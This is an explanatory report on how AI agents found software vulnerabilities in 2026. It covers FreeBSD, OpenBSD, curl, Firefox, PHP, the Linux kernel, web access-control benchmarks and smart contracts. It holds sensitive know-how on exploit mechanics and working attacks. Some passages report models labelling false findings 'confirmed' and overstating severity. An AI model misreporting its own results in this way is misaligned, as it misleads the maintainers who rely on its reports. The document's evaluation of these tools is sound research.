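After the post appeared, a reader gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the small models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested seven models on both versions, usually three times each. Every model found the flaw in the old version every time. On the repaired version, the models raised false alarms in 13 of 19 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was correct in all three runs. The most common argument was that an attacker could supply a negative length, but the code stores the length as a type that cannot be negative.

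These results weaken the evidence from the original test. Eight models that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight, because each model received a function with a flaw. The models did more than guess, since they identified the right overflow and most calculated the remaining space correctly. But the false alarms show that many of them could not tell whether the repair had worked.

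### The whole file

The code-analysis company Semgrep tested models with less help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire source file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. In 40 runs on each file, the models named the right function as their main finding once for OpenBSD and twice for FreeBSD.

The results improved when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight of their runs, though none worked out the full size of the overflow. With the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 usually noticed the missing check and the null pointer but overlooked the wraparound, and GPT-5.4 overlooked the wraparound every time. Fort's prompt had mentioned the wraparound but no other part of the explanation.

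Semgrep concluded that AISLE had shown only how easily a model can verify a flaw that someone else has found. It also presented its own whole-file test as following Anthropic's method, but Anthropic let Mythos Preview run the program and test suspected flaws, and ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw, because a model that succeeds in 30% of its runs has about a 6% chance of failing eight times in a row.

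Another company, Vidoc Security, put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 into a coding agent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

Fort's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, used a simple scanner that reads every file in a project rather than a hand-picked function. For each file, a cheap model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. The model then searches for flaws using worked examples of common types, and the scanner uses further model calls to challenge each finding. On the complete FreeBSD file, six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs.

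That is far better than Semgrep's results on the same flaw, even though most of Fort's models were smaller. General advice about common mistakes had largely replaced the specific hints. However, the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, an encryption library, and Fort does not report that it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

Fort acknowledged that the results of the first AISLE test were an upper limit on what small models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Many people took the test to mean that these models could do what Mythos Preview had done, which Fort had not claimed. Fort defends the method by arguing that a good scaffold narrows the search before the model looks closely, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. That is reasonable if the scaffold narrows the search without knowing where the flaw is, but in the first test Fort did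 the narrowing and already knew the flaw's location.

AISLE has stronger evidence from its full system. By AISLE's own count, the system and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini each earned credit for three FreeBSD security advisories in roughly the same period.

### One flawed function in a thousand

A tool that searches a whole project spends nearly all its time on code that has nothing wrong with it, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce a very large number. Suppose a large collection of software has 1,000,000 functions, of which 1,000 are flawed. A tool detects 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly reports 1% of the sound ones. It produces

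- 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 real reports
- 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alarms

Only 900 of the 10,890 reports, or about 8%, are real. At an hour per report, a person would need more than five working years to check them all.

Narrowing the search makes the same tool look much better:

| Code examined | Flawed functions | Real reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
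| All 1,000,000 functions | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 functions chosen by a ranking | 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1 function known to be flawed | 1 | 0.9 on average | 0 | 100% |

The ranking in the second row misses half of the flaws but makes the rest practical to check. The third row corresponds to AISLE's first test, where no false alarm was possible. Without narrowing the search, the tool would have to cut its false alarms from 1% of sound functions to about 0.09% for half of its reports to be real. The models in Fort's test on repaired code had far higher false alarm rates, although a freshly repaired function looks more like a flawed one than most code does.

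In the blog post *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar tried to reproduce Fort's results by running the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with the open model Gemma 4 31B. The scanner approved 30 findings. The blogger checked them all against the source code, and only one was a real defect, in which the program could wait for itself for ever. The famous overflow was not among the 30, but the model found it in all 17 repeat scans of the file containing it.

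The blogger then added a step in which the same model traced whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. This cut the 30 findings to five. When the blogger tested the step separately on the famous overflow, it kept the finding in all five runs.

Fort faced the same problem on a larger scale after scanning about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort sorted them by the scanner's confidence and reviewed only the top 30 to 40, with help from AI coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them. Model fees for all the experiments came to less than $100, not counting the time spent on review.

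### What people still supply

Even when an agent gets no hint about a particular flaw, a person usually chooses the software, decides how much to spend and judges the agent's findings. The choice of software can matter a great deal because flaws are more common in some code than in other code.

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Greg Otto (2026), a reporter at the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. AI helped even with choosing which software to search. Otto wanted a product that people used but that experts had searched less thoroughly than Linux. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested WordPress plugins, which account for more than 90% of the vulnerabilities found in WordPress, and in particular plugins that manage files. Otto chose WPIDE, which lets administrators edit and run code on their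 websites and has more than 40,000 active installations.

The model then told Otto to install the plugin, open its folder and search for a label that marks code handling requests from a browser. Otto didn't know what the label meant and treated the terms "like directions on a map". The search led to a cross-site request forgery flaw, which lets a malicious web page make a logged-in administrator's browser send a command the administrator never chose. WordPress plugins normally guard against this by checking a token that shows where the request came from. A security company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of Otto's report, and the flaw received a CVE number.

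The flaw was a new instance of a well-known class. In this case, the model gave the hints to the person. Otto set the goal and some limits on the target, and followed the model's instructions for six hours. This is only one success, though, and a reporter who found nothing in six hours would probably not have written the article.

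## What have agents found in widely used software, and is any of it new in kind?

The WPIDE flaw was in a plugin that experts had searched less thoroughly than the best-known software. Web browsers, encryption libraries and programming languages are a harder test for agents, because skilled people have examined them for decades. Their maintainers can also judge whether a report describes a vulnerability, a harmless bug or a mistake by the agent. Several of these projects published their assessments in 2026.

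### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, credited Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 with 22 security fixes, though Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 real bugs. Some of the flaws were in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Anthropic says Mozilla patched all of those in version 148.

Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview with 271 fixes, about 12 times as many. The stronger model probably accounts for much of the increase, but the number of fixes also depends on how much code a search covers and how long it runs.

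Some people objected to describing all 271 as zero-days. A zero-day has to be a vulnerability, and a fix doesn't prove that there was one. Browser developers normally fix bugs that can corrupt memory without spending weeks on whether an attacker could have used them. Mozilla has long grouped such bugs into a single entry in its advisories, with a note that it presumes an attacker could have exploited some of them with enough effort. The 271 are security fixes, and an unknown share of the bugs they fixed would have been useful to an attacker. "Zero-day" also misleads readers who take it to mean a flaw that attackers are already using.

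### curl and OpenSSL

The data-transfer program curl has more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. On 6 May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from someone who had scanned curl for the project using Mythos Preview. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's security team spent several hours checking them, agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug.

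Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing. However, other AI tools, including AISLE's system and OpenAI's Codex Security, had already searched curl, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities in eight to ten months. Mythos Preview could find only the bugs that remained, and Stenberg accepts that each round of fixes makes the next bug harder to find. The curl result also came from a single scan, whereas Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD. The result is therefore weak evidence about how Mythos Preview compares with the earlier tools, but it does show that a model's own "confirmed" label is unreliable.

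The scan found no memory flaws in 178,000 lines of curl's C code, although C makes such mistakes easy. The scan's report attributed this to curl's defences, such as limiting how large its storage areas can grow and setting a maximum whenever it reads a number from text. Such rules remove many flaws of the same kind at once, so an agent has fewer familiar mistakes to find.

Stenberg still considers AI tools much better than the older programs that analyse source code. An AI tool can detect when a comment doesn't match the code below it, or when the code breaks an internet protocol's specification. It can also examine code written for computers on which the project cannot run its usual analysis. heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* recalls that Stenberg was complaining about worthless AI bug reports at the start of the year, but by May was describing a flood of good ones.

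AISLE's system found all 12 of the vulnerabilities fixed in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, an encryption library. OpenSSL's developers rated one of them high severity. In that one, the library copied a value from an encrypted message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the value's length. This is a buffer overflow, much like the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found.

The "12 of 12" for OpenSSL and the "one of five" for curl measure different things. The curl figure is the share of the model's reports that were correct. The OpenSSL figure is the share of one release's fixes that came from AISLE, and it would be the same whether AISLE had sent 12 reports or 100. It is good evidence that an AI system can find flaws in a library that experts watch closely, but it doesn't show how many of AISLE's reports were false alarms.

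### What went wrong in PHP

The most serious flaws in the record so far were in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and Wikipedia. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Wiz, puts PHP's share of the world's websites at 70%. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released patches for two critical vulnerabilities that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

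A PHP process on a server handles visitors' requests one after another. It gives each request some memory, up to a limit, and takes all of it back when the request ends. If a request reaches the limit, PHP abandons it by stopping partway through its work and jumping straight to its clean-up code.

The first vulnerability, CVE-2026-109618, arises when the jump interrupts PHP halfway through building a piece of data. The clean-up code then treats the unfinished piece as complete. With one common way of running PHP, a visitor could trigger this before any of the website's own code had run.

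The second, CVE-2026-109619, is a use-after-free involving variables that outlive a request. After a fatal error, one of these variables may still hold the address of memory that PHP has freed. If the next request uses that address before PHP resets the variable, it reads or changes memory that now holds something else.

Many people had come close to these flaws before. The main events were as follows.

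| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Stefan Esser, a PHP security researcher, finds the first remotely exploitable flaw involving PHP's memory limit |
| 2020 | A user reports that long variables can exhaust the memory and leave temporary files behind |
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees the first signs of the first vulnerability while repairing a flaw from an outside audit |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an AI-assisted audit |
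| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI each report the root cause to PHP |
| 24 August 2026 | Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 21 October 2026 | PHP releases the patches |

Esser's earlier flaw, which was related but separate, dates from 2004. Tzadik and colleagues trace the 2026 vulnerabilities to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, although they also say the underlying weaknesses are decades old.

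### The agents' part in the PHP discovery

In *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, Calif says that Esser inspired its work on PHP and that the first result came within days of "asking the right questions" about Esser's earlier findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, named after a programme focused on widely used open-source projects, identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. So people chose the target and supplied a theory about where it might be weak, and the model helped them find a way to attack it.

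That theory seems to have mattered. Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because other groups had already examined PHP extensively with AI, including one search earlier in the year that used Mythos Preview. So the PHP case is closer to Big Sleep's search for variants of recent bugs than to the one-paragraph request that led to the OpenBSD flaw.

PHP's security team had known about the root cause for two years, so it was not strictly a zero-day either. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), developers had thought of a possible attack in 2024 but found no concrete way to carry it out. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions, and the team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

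In August, the three groups added proof that a visitor could reach the flaw and do real damage, and fixing it at once became the top priority. Tzadik and colleagues think the exploit was near the limit of what human researchers could practically build, and that AI models made it feasible. The three groups reached this neglected problem within two weeks of each other, which suggests the models had recently become good enough to help, though Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and the groups may have had similar reasons to look at PHP.

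### A rule for finding more of them

Sebastian Bergmann, who develops testing tools for PHP, wondered whether a program could find flaws like these systematically. In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) describes turning the second vulnerability into a rule that when PHP takes back a request's memory, no surviving variable may hold an address inside it. The rule can serve as a test for any request, even if nobody knows where the flaw is.

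Bergmann built one tool that makes PHP run out of memory at any chosen moment, and another that checks the rule. The second tool records where a request's data was stored and, after PHP reclaims that memory, searches the surviving variables for addresses in it. It can replace any such address with an inaccessible one, so that PHP crashes if a later request follows it, and the crash identifies the variable.

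Two weeks after the October patches, a run meant to confirm a known bug crashed in a different place. The check traced the crash to the part of PHP that stores time zones. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-129496, scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and PHP fixed it on 19 November. Bergmann's flaw broke the same general rule as the problem patched in October and needed a further release, although Tzadik and colleagues had written that the October patch removed every variant.

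PHP already had more than 20,000 test files and a fuzzer. Bergmann gives four reasons why they had missed this kind of flaw:

- The fuzzer ran one request per input and carried nothing over, but an outdated address does no harm until a second request uses it.
- PHP checks its memory limit only when it needs a large new block, so a fuzzer rarely makes the memory run out at one particular point.
- The automatic tests that used AddressSanitizer ran special versions of PHP for debugging, which do not shut down in the same way as the versions on real servers.
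- In those tests, PHP did not release leftover memory after a normal request, so AddressSanitizer had no misuse to detect.

The tests had therefore been checking a program that differed from the one on people's servers. A model that reads the code can detect what happens between two requests even if no test covers it. But once a person has stated the rule, an ordinary program can also check it without a language model.

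Bergmann calls the PHP flaws a class, which is true in the narrow sense that they share a cause in how PHP ends a request. The broader types of flaw they belong to are old. Tzadik and colleagues describe all of them as memory-safety flaws, and MITRE's catalogue has long listed use-after-free and poor cleanup after an error. Esser had found a flaw involving the same memory limit 22 years earlier. On the four-part scale of novelty, agents helped to find new instances, and a person then described what they had in common.

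### What the large totals count

The number of flaws found by AI grew very large in 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one automated run on the Linux kernel in which a model found 948 local privilege escalations, which are flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The agents also proposed a patch for each one. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* adds that the run found 219 flaws that leak information, and that the model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, found about five times as many privilege escalations as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July.

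The run cost about $1.2 million in model fees, or roughly $1,280 per privilege escalation, according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. This average includes the failed attempts, unlike the $50 figure for the successful OpenBSD run. Kovacs also reports that the agents built a working attack for each of the 948 flaws, which is much stronger evidence than a list of suspicious lines of code.

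Even so, a third of the 948 were not zero-days, because people were already discussing them in public, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The other 630 or so may have been unknown. A generated patch is also only a proposal until the kernel's maintainers review and accept it.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to the company's strongest models so that they can repair important software. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 1,590 were real flaws, but only about 1,090 deserved that rating, so the model had overstated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws.

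The number of findings shrinks with each further step, as a reviewer confirms them, somebody reports them, and the maintainers fix them. Review is slow and can delay the later steps. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had several hundred possible Linux bugs that nobody had yet checked, and he did not want to send the maintainers unverified reports. A total of "findings" may therefore be many times larger than the number of flaws fixed, and the gap can widen as models improve.

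Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, PHP's maintainers published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation links the growth in reports to AI-assisted research, but AI may not have produced all the bad ones. Some of the duplicates may also have been correct. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the same root cause, and the second and third reports of it would not increase a count of published CVEs.

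Experts can disagree about a flaw's severity even when they agree that it is real. In the days before the PHP patches, screenshots online showed a maximum score of 10.0 for one of the vulnerabilities, while Tzadik and colleagues give 9.2 as the highest. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, agrees that the danger was real but says that most of the details in the leak were wrong, including its suggested stopgap, a single change to PHP's settings. Anthropic made the OpenBSD flaw famous, but OpenBSD treated it as a reliability issue.

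### Are AI-found flaws different?

Google's September 2026 analysis of how AI is changing the discovery of vulnerabilities found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on a computer from somewhere else (Kovacs, 2026). The PHP vulnerabilities fit that pattern.

There are at least two possible explanations. Agents may be better than people at finding such flaws, perhaps because finding them often requires following data through many functions. Or the people who run agents may point them at code that handles data from the internet and report only the worst results. Anthropic's scaffold did something like this by giving the highest priority to files that process outside data and sending experts the most serious findings first.

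A simple example shows how strong the second effect could be. Suppose that 10% of the flaws in some software allow remote code execution, and that people and agents find every kind of flaw equally well. People report everything they find, while the agents' operators report every remote code execution flaw but only a quarter of the others. Out of 100 flaws found by agents, the operators report 10 that allow remote code execution and about 22 others. Remote code execution flaws therefore make up 31% of the agents' reports, compared with 10% of the people's. Although the two are equally good at finding such flaws, agents would seem about three times as likely to find them.

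Neither explanation implies that the flaws are of a new kind. Remote code execution is an effect that many old classes of flaw, including path traversal, can produce. Google's finding is important for deciding which patches to install first but has little bearing on novelty.

### Stenberg and Mozilla

In the same post about curl, Stenberg wrote that AI tools find "the usual and established kind of errors we already know about". This is the best-known statement of the view that agents find only familiar kinds of flaw. The curl team had not seen any AI report a new kind of vulnerability.

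Mozilla's verdict on Mythos Preview sounds much more favourable. Mozilla said it had found no category of vulnerability that people can find and the model cannot. The two statements answer different questions, though many readers would take one as dismissing the technology and the other as celebrating it.

Let K be the set of vulnerability classes that are already known, H the classes that people find in a program, and A the classes that agents find in it. Stenberg's statement is that everything in A is also in K. Mozilla's is that everything in H is also in A. Together they give

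H ⊆ A ⊆ K

which is perfectly consistent. If people and agents both find overflows, use-after-frees and missing permission checks, and neither finds anything else, both statements are true. They would conflict only if people had also found a class outside K during the comparison. To satisfy Mozilla, agents would then have had to find it too, and that would have contradicted Stenberg.

So an agent could match a very good human researcher in every category without ever finding a new class of flaw. Flaws of familiar kinds can still be hard to find: the OpenBSD flaw combined three familiar errors and remained in the code for 27 years.

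Both statements have limits. Stenberg was describing curl, a mature program with strong defences against common mistakes. The Mythos Preview scan had used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to decide which variants to look for, and a search of that kind will mostly find flaws similar to those already found, whatever the model is capable of. Mozilla's statement is about categories of flaws, so it would hold even for an agent that found one easy example in each category and missed most of the hard ones.

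Both organisations were also judging the models of spring 2026. Stenberg's observation was accurate for curl, but Shared-Parser Confusion, a later attack technique, is a counterexample to it as a general claim about AI.

### How often do people find a new class?

Agents have no new classes of vulnerability on record, which would count heavily against them if human researchers found new classes regularly. Nobody keeps an exact count, but two public lists give a rough idea of how often humans find them.

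One is a yearly list of the ten best new web hacking techniques from PortSwigger, a company that makes tools for testing websites. Researchers nominate and vote for candidates, and a panel chooses the final ten. The winner for 2023 was a set of methods for exploiting race conditions, flaws in which the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous actions happens first. Race conditions had been known for decades, so even that year's top technique did not introduce a new class of flaw. Because the list always has ten places, it cannot show whether researchers invented more techniques in one year than in another.

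The other is MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, to which MITRE added only five entries in its three releases from November 2024 to September 2025. One covers programs that use the unencrypted web protocol HTTP where they should use HTTPS, a mistake that was common long before it had its own entry. Two concern computer hardware, and two concern AI models. One of the AI entries describes prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads contains instructions from an attacker. Prompt injection was a new class of weakness that, like prototype pollution in JavaScript, arrived with a new technology. It could hardly have existed before people built products on language models.

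The catalogue therefore gives a generous upper estimate of the number of new classes. In the roughly 14 months those releases covered, the CVE list gained about 50,000 vulnerabilities, or about 10,000 for each new catalogue entry.

Suppose agents found new classes at the same rate. The chance that *n* confirmed flaws would include no new class is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Confirmed flaws | Chance of no new class |
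|---|---|
| 12 (AISLE's flaws in the OpenSSL release) | 99.9% |
| 271 (the Firefox fixes) | 97% |
| 1,090 (Glasswing's confirmed serious flaws) | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

Agents as inventive as people would therefore probably have found no new class of flaw in any of these projects. We can't tell from the record so far whether agents are that inventive or will never find a new class. It would take tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, none of a new class, to be strong evidence that agents are less inventive than people.

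The calculation is crude because a new class of vulnerability seldom comes from a random report. It usually comes from a specialist who has studied one technology for a long time and is looking for something unusual. If the world has a few hundred such people, their individual rate is far higher than one in 10,000. A fairer comparison would give an agent the same task and the same amount of time as these specialists. In the Firefox, curl and Linux searches, any kind of vulnerability counted, and finding a familiar one was the quickest way to succeed.

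The methods for checking results also favour known kinds of flaw. AddressSanitizer detects misuse of memory, and the test for each privilege escalation in the Linux run was whether the agent gained full control. An agent that noticed a new kind of mistake would have had trouble proving it if the mistake caused no crash and gave an attacker no obvious benefit. Another model might then have rejected the report as uninteresting.

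## Can agents find flaws that do not crash the program?

Memory errors account for many of the agents' best-known discoveries, including the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD. AddressSanitizer can check for these errors in both a video player and an operating system, so an agent can make hundreds of wrong guesses and report only the errors it confirms.

Logic flaws do not crash the program, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the near-perfect check for these flaws that they had for memory errors. To test for a logic flaw, someone has to know what the program should forbid.

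### Whose invoice is it?

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web application that displays invoices. A customer opens a page whose address contains the invoice's number. The program checks that the customer is logged in, looks up the invoice in its database and shows it. It doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the customer, so a customer who changes the number in the address can read somebody else's invoice.

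The program shows invoice *r* to user *u* if

logged_in(u)

when the rule should be

logged_in(u) and account(u) = account(r)

A program doesn't crash when a customer opens another customer's invoice. The database returns the record the program queried, and the same lines of code run as for a legitimate request, so a fuzzer would detect nothing unusual.

An agent that reads the code might notice that the database stores an account number with every invoice, and infer that invoices have owners. It then has to decide whether only the owner may read them. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same code would be correct in an application where everyone shares the invoices. The agent also has to make sure that no other part of the program already limits each customer to their own records, which may mean reading code far from the invoice page. And some people, such as the company's accountants,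 may have good reason to see every invoice.

Once the agent has decided what the rule is, testing it is easy. The agent can create two accounts, put an unusual word in an invoice belonging to one, and check whether the other account can retrieve that word.

### Oracles for different flaws

Other flaws need different oracles, and they vary in how much somebody has to decide beforehand.

| Kind of flaw | What an automatic test can look for | What somebody must know first |
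|---|---|---|
| Memory error | A sanitizer reports a bad read or write | Nothing about the program's purpose |
| Forbidden read | A marker planted in one user's data reaches another user | Who may see the data |
| Forbidden change | The database has changed after the request | Who may make the change |
| Theft from a smart contract | The attacker has more money than before | Very little |
| Cryptographic mistake | The software accepts a forged certificate | What the published standard requires |

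*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a study of 46 flaws, detects forbidden reads with planted markers and forbidden changes by inspecting the database. The server's replies alone are unreliable evidence, especially for changes, because a server may report success without having done anything.

Even a good test of this kind shows only that something happened, not that it was wrong. An agent that has misunderstood the rule can write a test, run it and mistake the expected result for proof of a flaw. Some of the false positives in the web applications that Bajaj and colleagues examined arose this way. They still consider agents well suited to finding logic flaws, because otherwise an expert has to spend time writing tests for each application.

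### Thirty missing or mistaken checks

The invoice flaw is a failure of access control, the part of a program that decides who may do what. In November 2025, the same kind of failure in OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers.

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 real access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. All the flaws became public in July 2025 or later, so they were probably not in the tested model's training data. A typical application had about 150,000 lines of code and 220 routes, which are addresses the application responds to, such as the one for invoices.

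CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analysers, check source code against prepared rules without running it. They found none of the 30 flaws, though Semgrep raised 6,398 alarms. An agent using the open model MiniMax-2.5 found three when it was asked to audit each application without further guidance. It used an average of 59 of its 200 available steps and usually stopped because it considered the audit complete.

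ABSENTIA is a scaffold that makes the same model work more systematically. Agents first map the application's routes. A separate agent then takes each route, writes down what that route should guarantee, finds the code that is supposed to enforce it, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. The researchers also tested a version that went through the routes without writing down the guarantees.

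| How the agent worked | Flaws found, out of 30 | Reports per application | Share of reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to explore | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| One route at a time | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| One route at a time, with written guarantees | 19 | 77 | 51% |

Most of the improvement came from visiting every route, so the undirected agent's main weakness was coverage. The penetration-testing agents that never reached the vulnerable page had much the same problem. The undirected agent's reports were more often correct, but it made so few that it missed nearly all the flaws.

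Writing down the guarantees cut the number of reports by a third, but it may not have made the remaining ones more accurate. Another model supplied the percentages in the table. When a human reviewer checked a sample without knowing which version had produced each report, the two versions did about equally well, at 42% and 43%.

ABSENTIA found 19 flaws, and it stopped reporting 17 of them once the developers had fixed them. In eight of its 11 misses, an agent had read the right route but failed to see the problem. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes were on the map, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5. So directing an agent to the right code helps a great deal, but the agent may still miss a broken rule.

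The median model fee was $44 per application. A person reading 77 reports at an hour each would need about two working weeks and would spend roughly half of that time on false alarms.

### Checks on the wrong object

An application can also check permissions but check the wrong thing. Suppose a request names an account and an invoice to delete. The program confirms that the user may manage the account, then deletes the invoice by its number, without checking that the invoice belongs to that account. A user could delete another customer's invoice by naming it alongside their own account. A tool that only looks for a permission check would find one and miss the flaw.

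Semgrep (2026) tested three AI tools on 275 labelled cases from four code repositories. Some cases had a flaw in how the program controls access to particular objects, and others did not. Anthropic's Claude Security, running Mythos, found 13.9% of the known flaws, and 80.1% of its reports were correct. OpenAI's Codex Security found 11.3%. Semgrep's own product, which combines a model with rules that trace data through the program, found 59.9%, and 57.5% of its reports were correct.

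The company was testing its own product, so its lead over the competition deserves some caution. But the trade-off resembles the one in ABSENTIA. A broad search that reports little makes few mistakes but misses most of the flaws, while a systematic search finds more and gives people more reports to check. A year earlier, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested Claude Code, with the model Sonnet 4, on 11 Python applications. The agent found 46 real vulnerabilities of several kinds, but 86% of its reports were false.

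### Business rules with the names removed

Business-logic flaws are a broader group, in which a user breaks one of an application's own rules through steps that each look legitimate. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents AnonVul, a benchmark built from 132 real flaws of this kind. Many involve permissions, but others involve the sequence of steps or the state of an order or account.

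One example comes from Graylog, a program for managing system logs, where users could create access tokens, which work like passwords, for their own accounts. The program checked whether a user had permission to create a token, but not whether the token was for that user's own account. An ordinary user could therefore create a token for an administrator and act with the administrator's powers. The server's reply looked the same whether the token was for the user or for someone else. The benchmark's hidden oracle detects the attack by comparing the user who made the request with the owner of the new token.

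Every flaw in the benchmark needed a custom oracle of this kind, and people checked each oracle against the published flaw and its fix. That makes the scores trustworthy, but an agent searching for unknown flaws has no such oracle.

Yang and colleagues also removed product names and other identifying details so that a model could not succeed by remembering a published flaw. The best of six systems, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, succeeded in 23.1% of its attempts. Its success rate was 19.7% with only the running application and 26.5% when it could also read the source code. Together, the six systems found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once.

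On 20 selected flaws, putting the names back raised the average success rate from 21% to 41%. Some of that increase comes from memory of old security reports, which would not help find an unknown flaw, and some comes from ordinary knowledge of how a product works, which a real searcher would also have. The rate for new flaws in well-known software may therefore lie between the two figures.

Each attempt in the main test was limited to 20 minutes and $5. Yang and colleagues retested ten of the unsolved flaws with limits of an hour and $50 per attempt, and added two stronger models. Only eight of 160 attempts succeeded, five of them within the original limits. OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark does not measure how well that model can find such flaws.

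The researchers read all 1,353 failed attempts in the main test. In 35% of them, the agent never worked out which users should be barred from which actions. For example, a flaw in the code-hosting program Gitea let a collaborator with read-only access obtain a release that its owner had not yet published. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in the program but did not realise that the release was unpublished, or that the collaborator should not have it. As in AgentCyberRange, the benchmark gave no credit for the four defects.

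In another 14% of failures, the agent misjudged its own results. One model thought it had succeeded because the server returned a success status, although the page said that the user was not authorised. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) found that two agent systems, one using GPT-5 and the other Claude Code, consistently missed business-logic flaws in practice challenges because they focused on common technical mistakes such as injections.

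### Stolen money as an oracle

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. Their transactions are public, and their source code often is too. A researcher can copy the blockchain as it stood at a given moment and attack the copy without touching anyone's money.

In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this to build SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent receives a contract's code and has an hour to write a program that attacks it. The benchmark runs the program on the copied blockchain and checks whether the agent's balance has risen by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's main currency. Smaller gains don't count because they can come from legitimate trading.

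Checking whether a stranger can take a contract's money works as a general test for many logic flaws, because anyone who can do so has almost certainly broken a rule, even an unwritten one. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer by exploiting code that rounded in the wrong direction. The loss was obvious even though the arithmetic did not crash. The test misses flaws that destroy money or lock it up without enriching the attacker.

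Ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of the 405 contracts, with eight attempts allowed for each. Some of the models had probably seen reports of the older attacks. Three of the models succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Every contract in the benchmark was known to be vulnerable, which is a large hint.

Xiao and colleagues then removed that hint. On 3 October 2025, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. From more than nine million contracts, they had selected ones that were in active use, had published source code and involved at least $1,000. Both models found two zero-days.

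One flaw was in a contract with a function that estimated a user's rewards. The developers had forgotten to mark the function as read-only, so each estimate added tokens to the user's balance. The other contract collected trading fees for whoever had created a token. If the creator had not named a recipient, anyone could name themselves and withdraw the fees. Four days after the agents found this flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

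The two flaws were worth $3,694, and running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. An average run cost $1.22, but nearly all the runs found nothing, so finding each flaw cost $1,738 on average. Both flaws were simple mistakes of familiar kinds. Nobody knows how many other flaws the 2,849 contracts contained, so a detection rate can't be calculated from this search.

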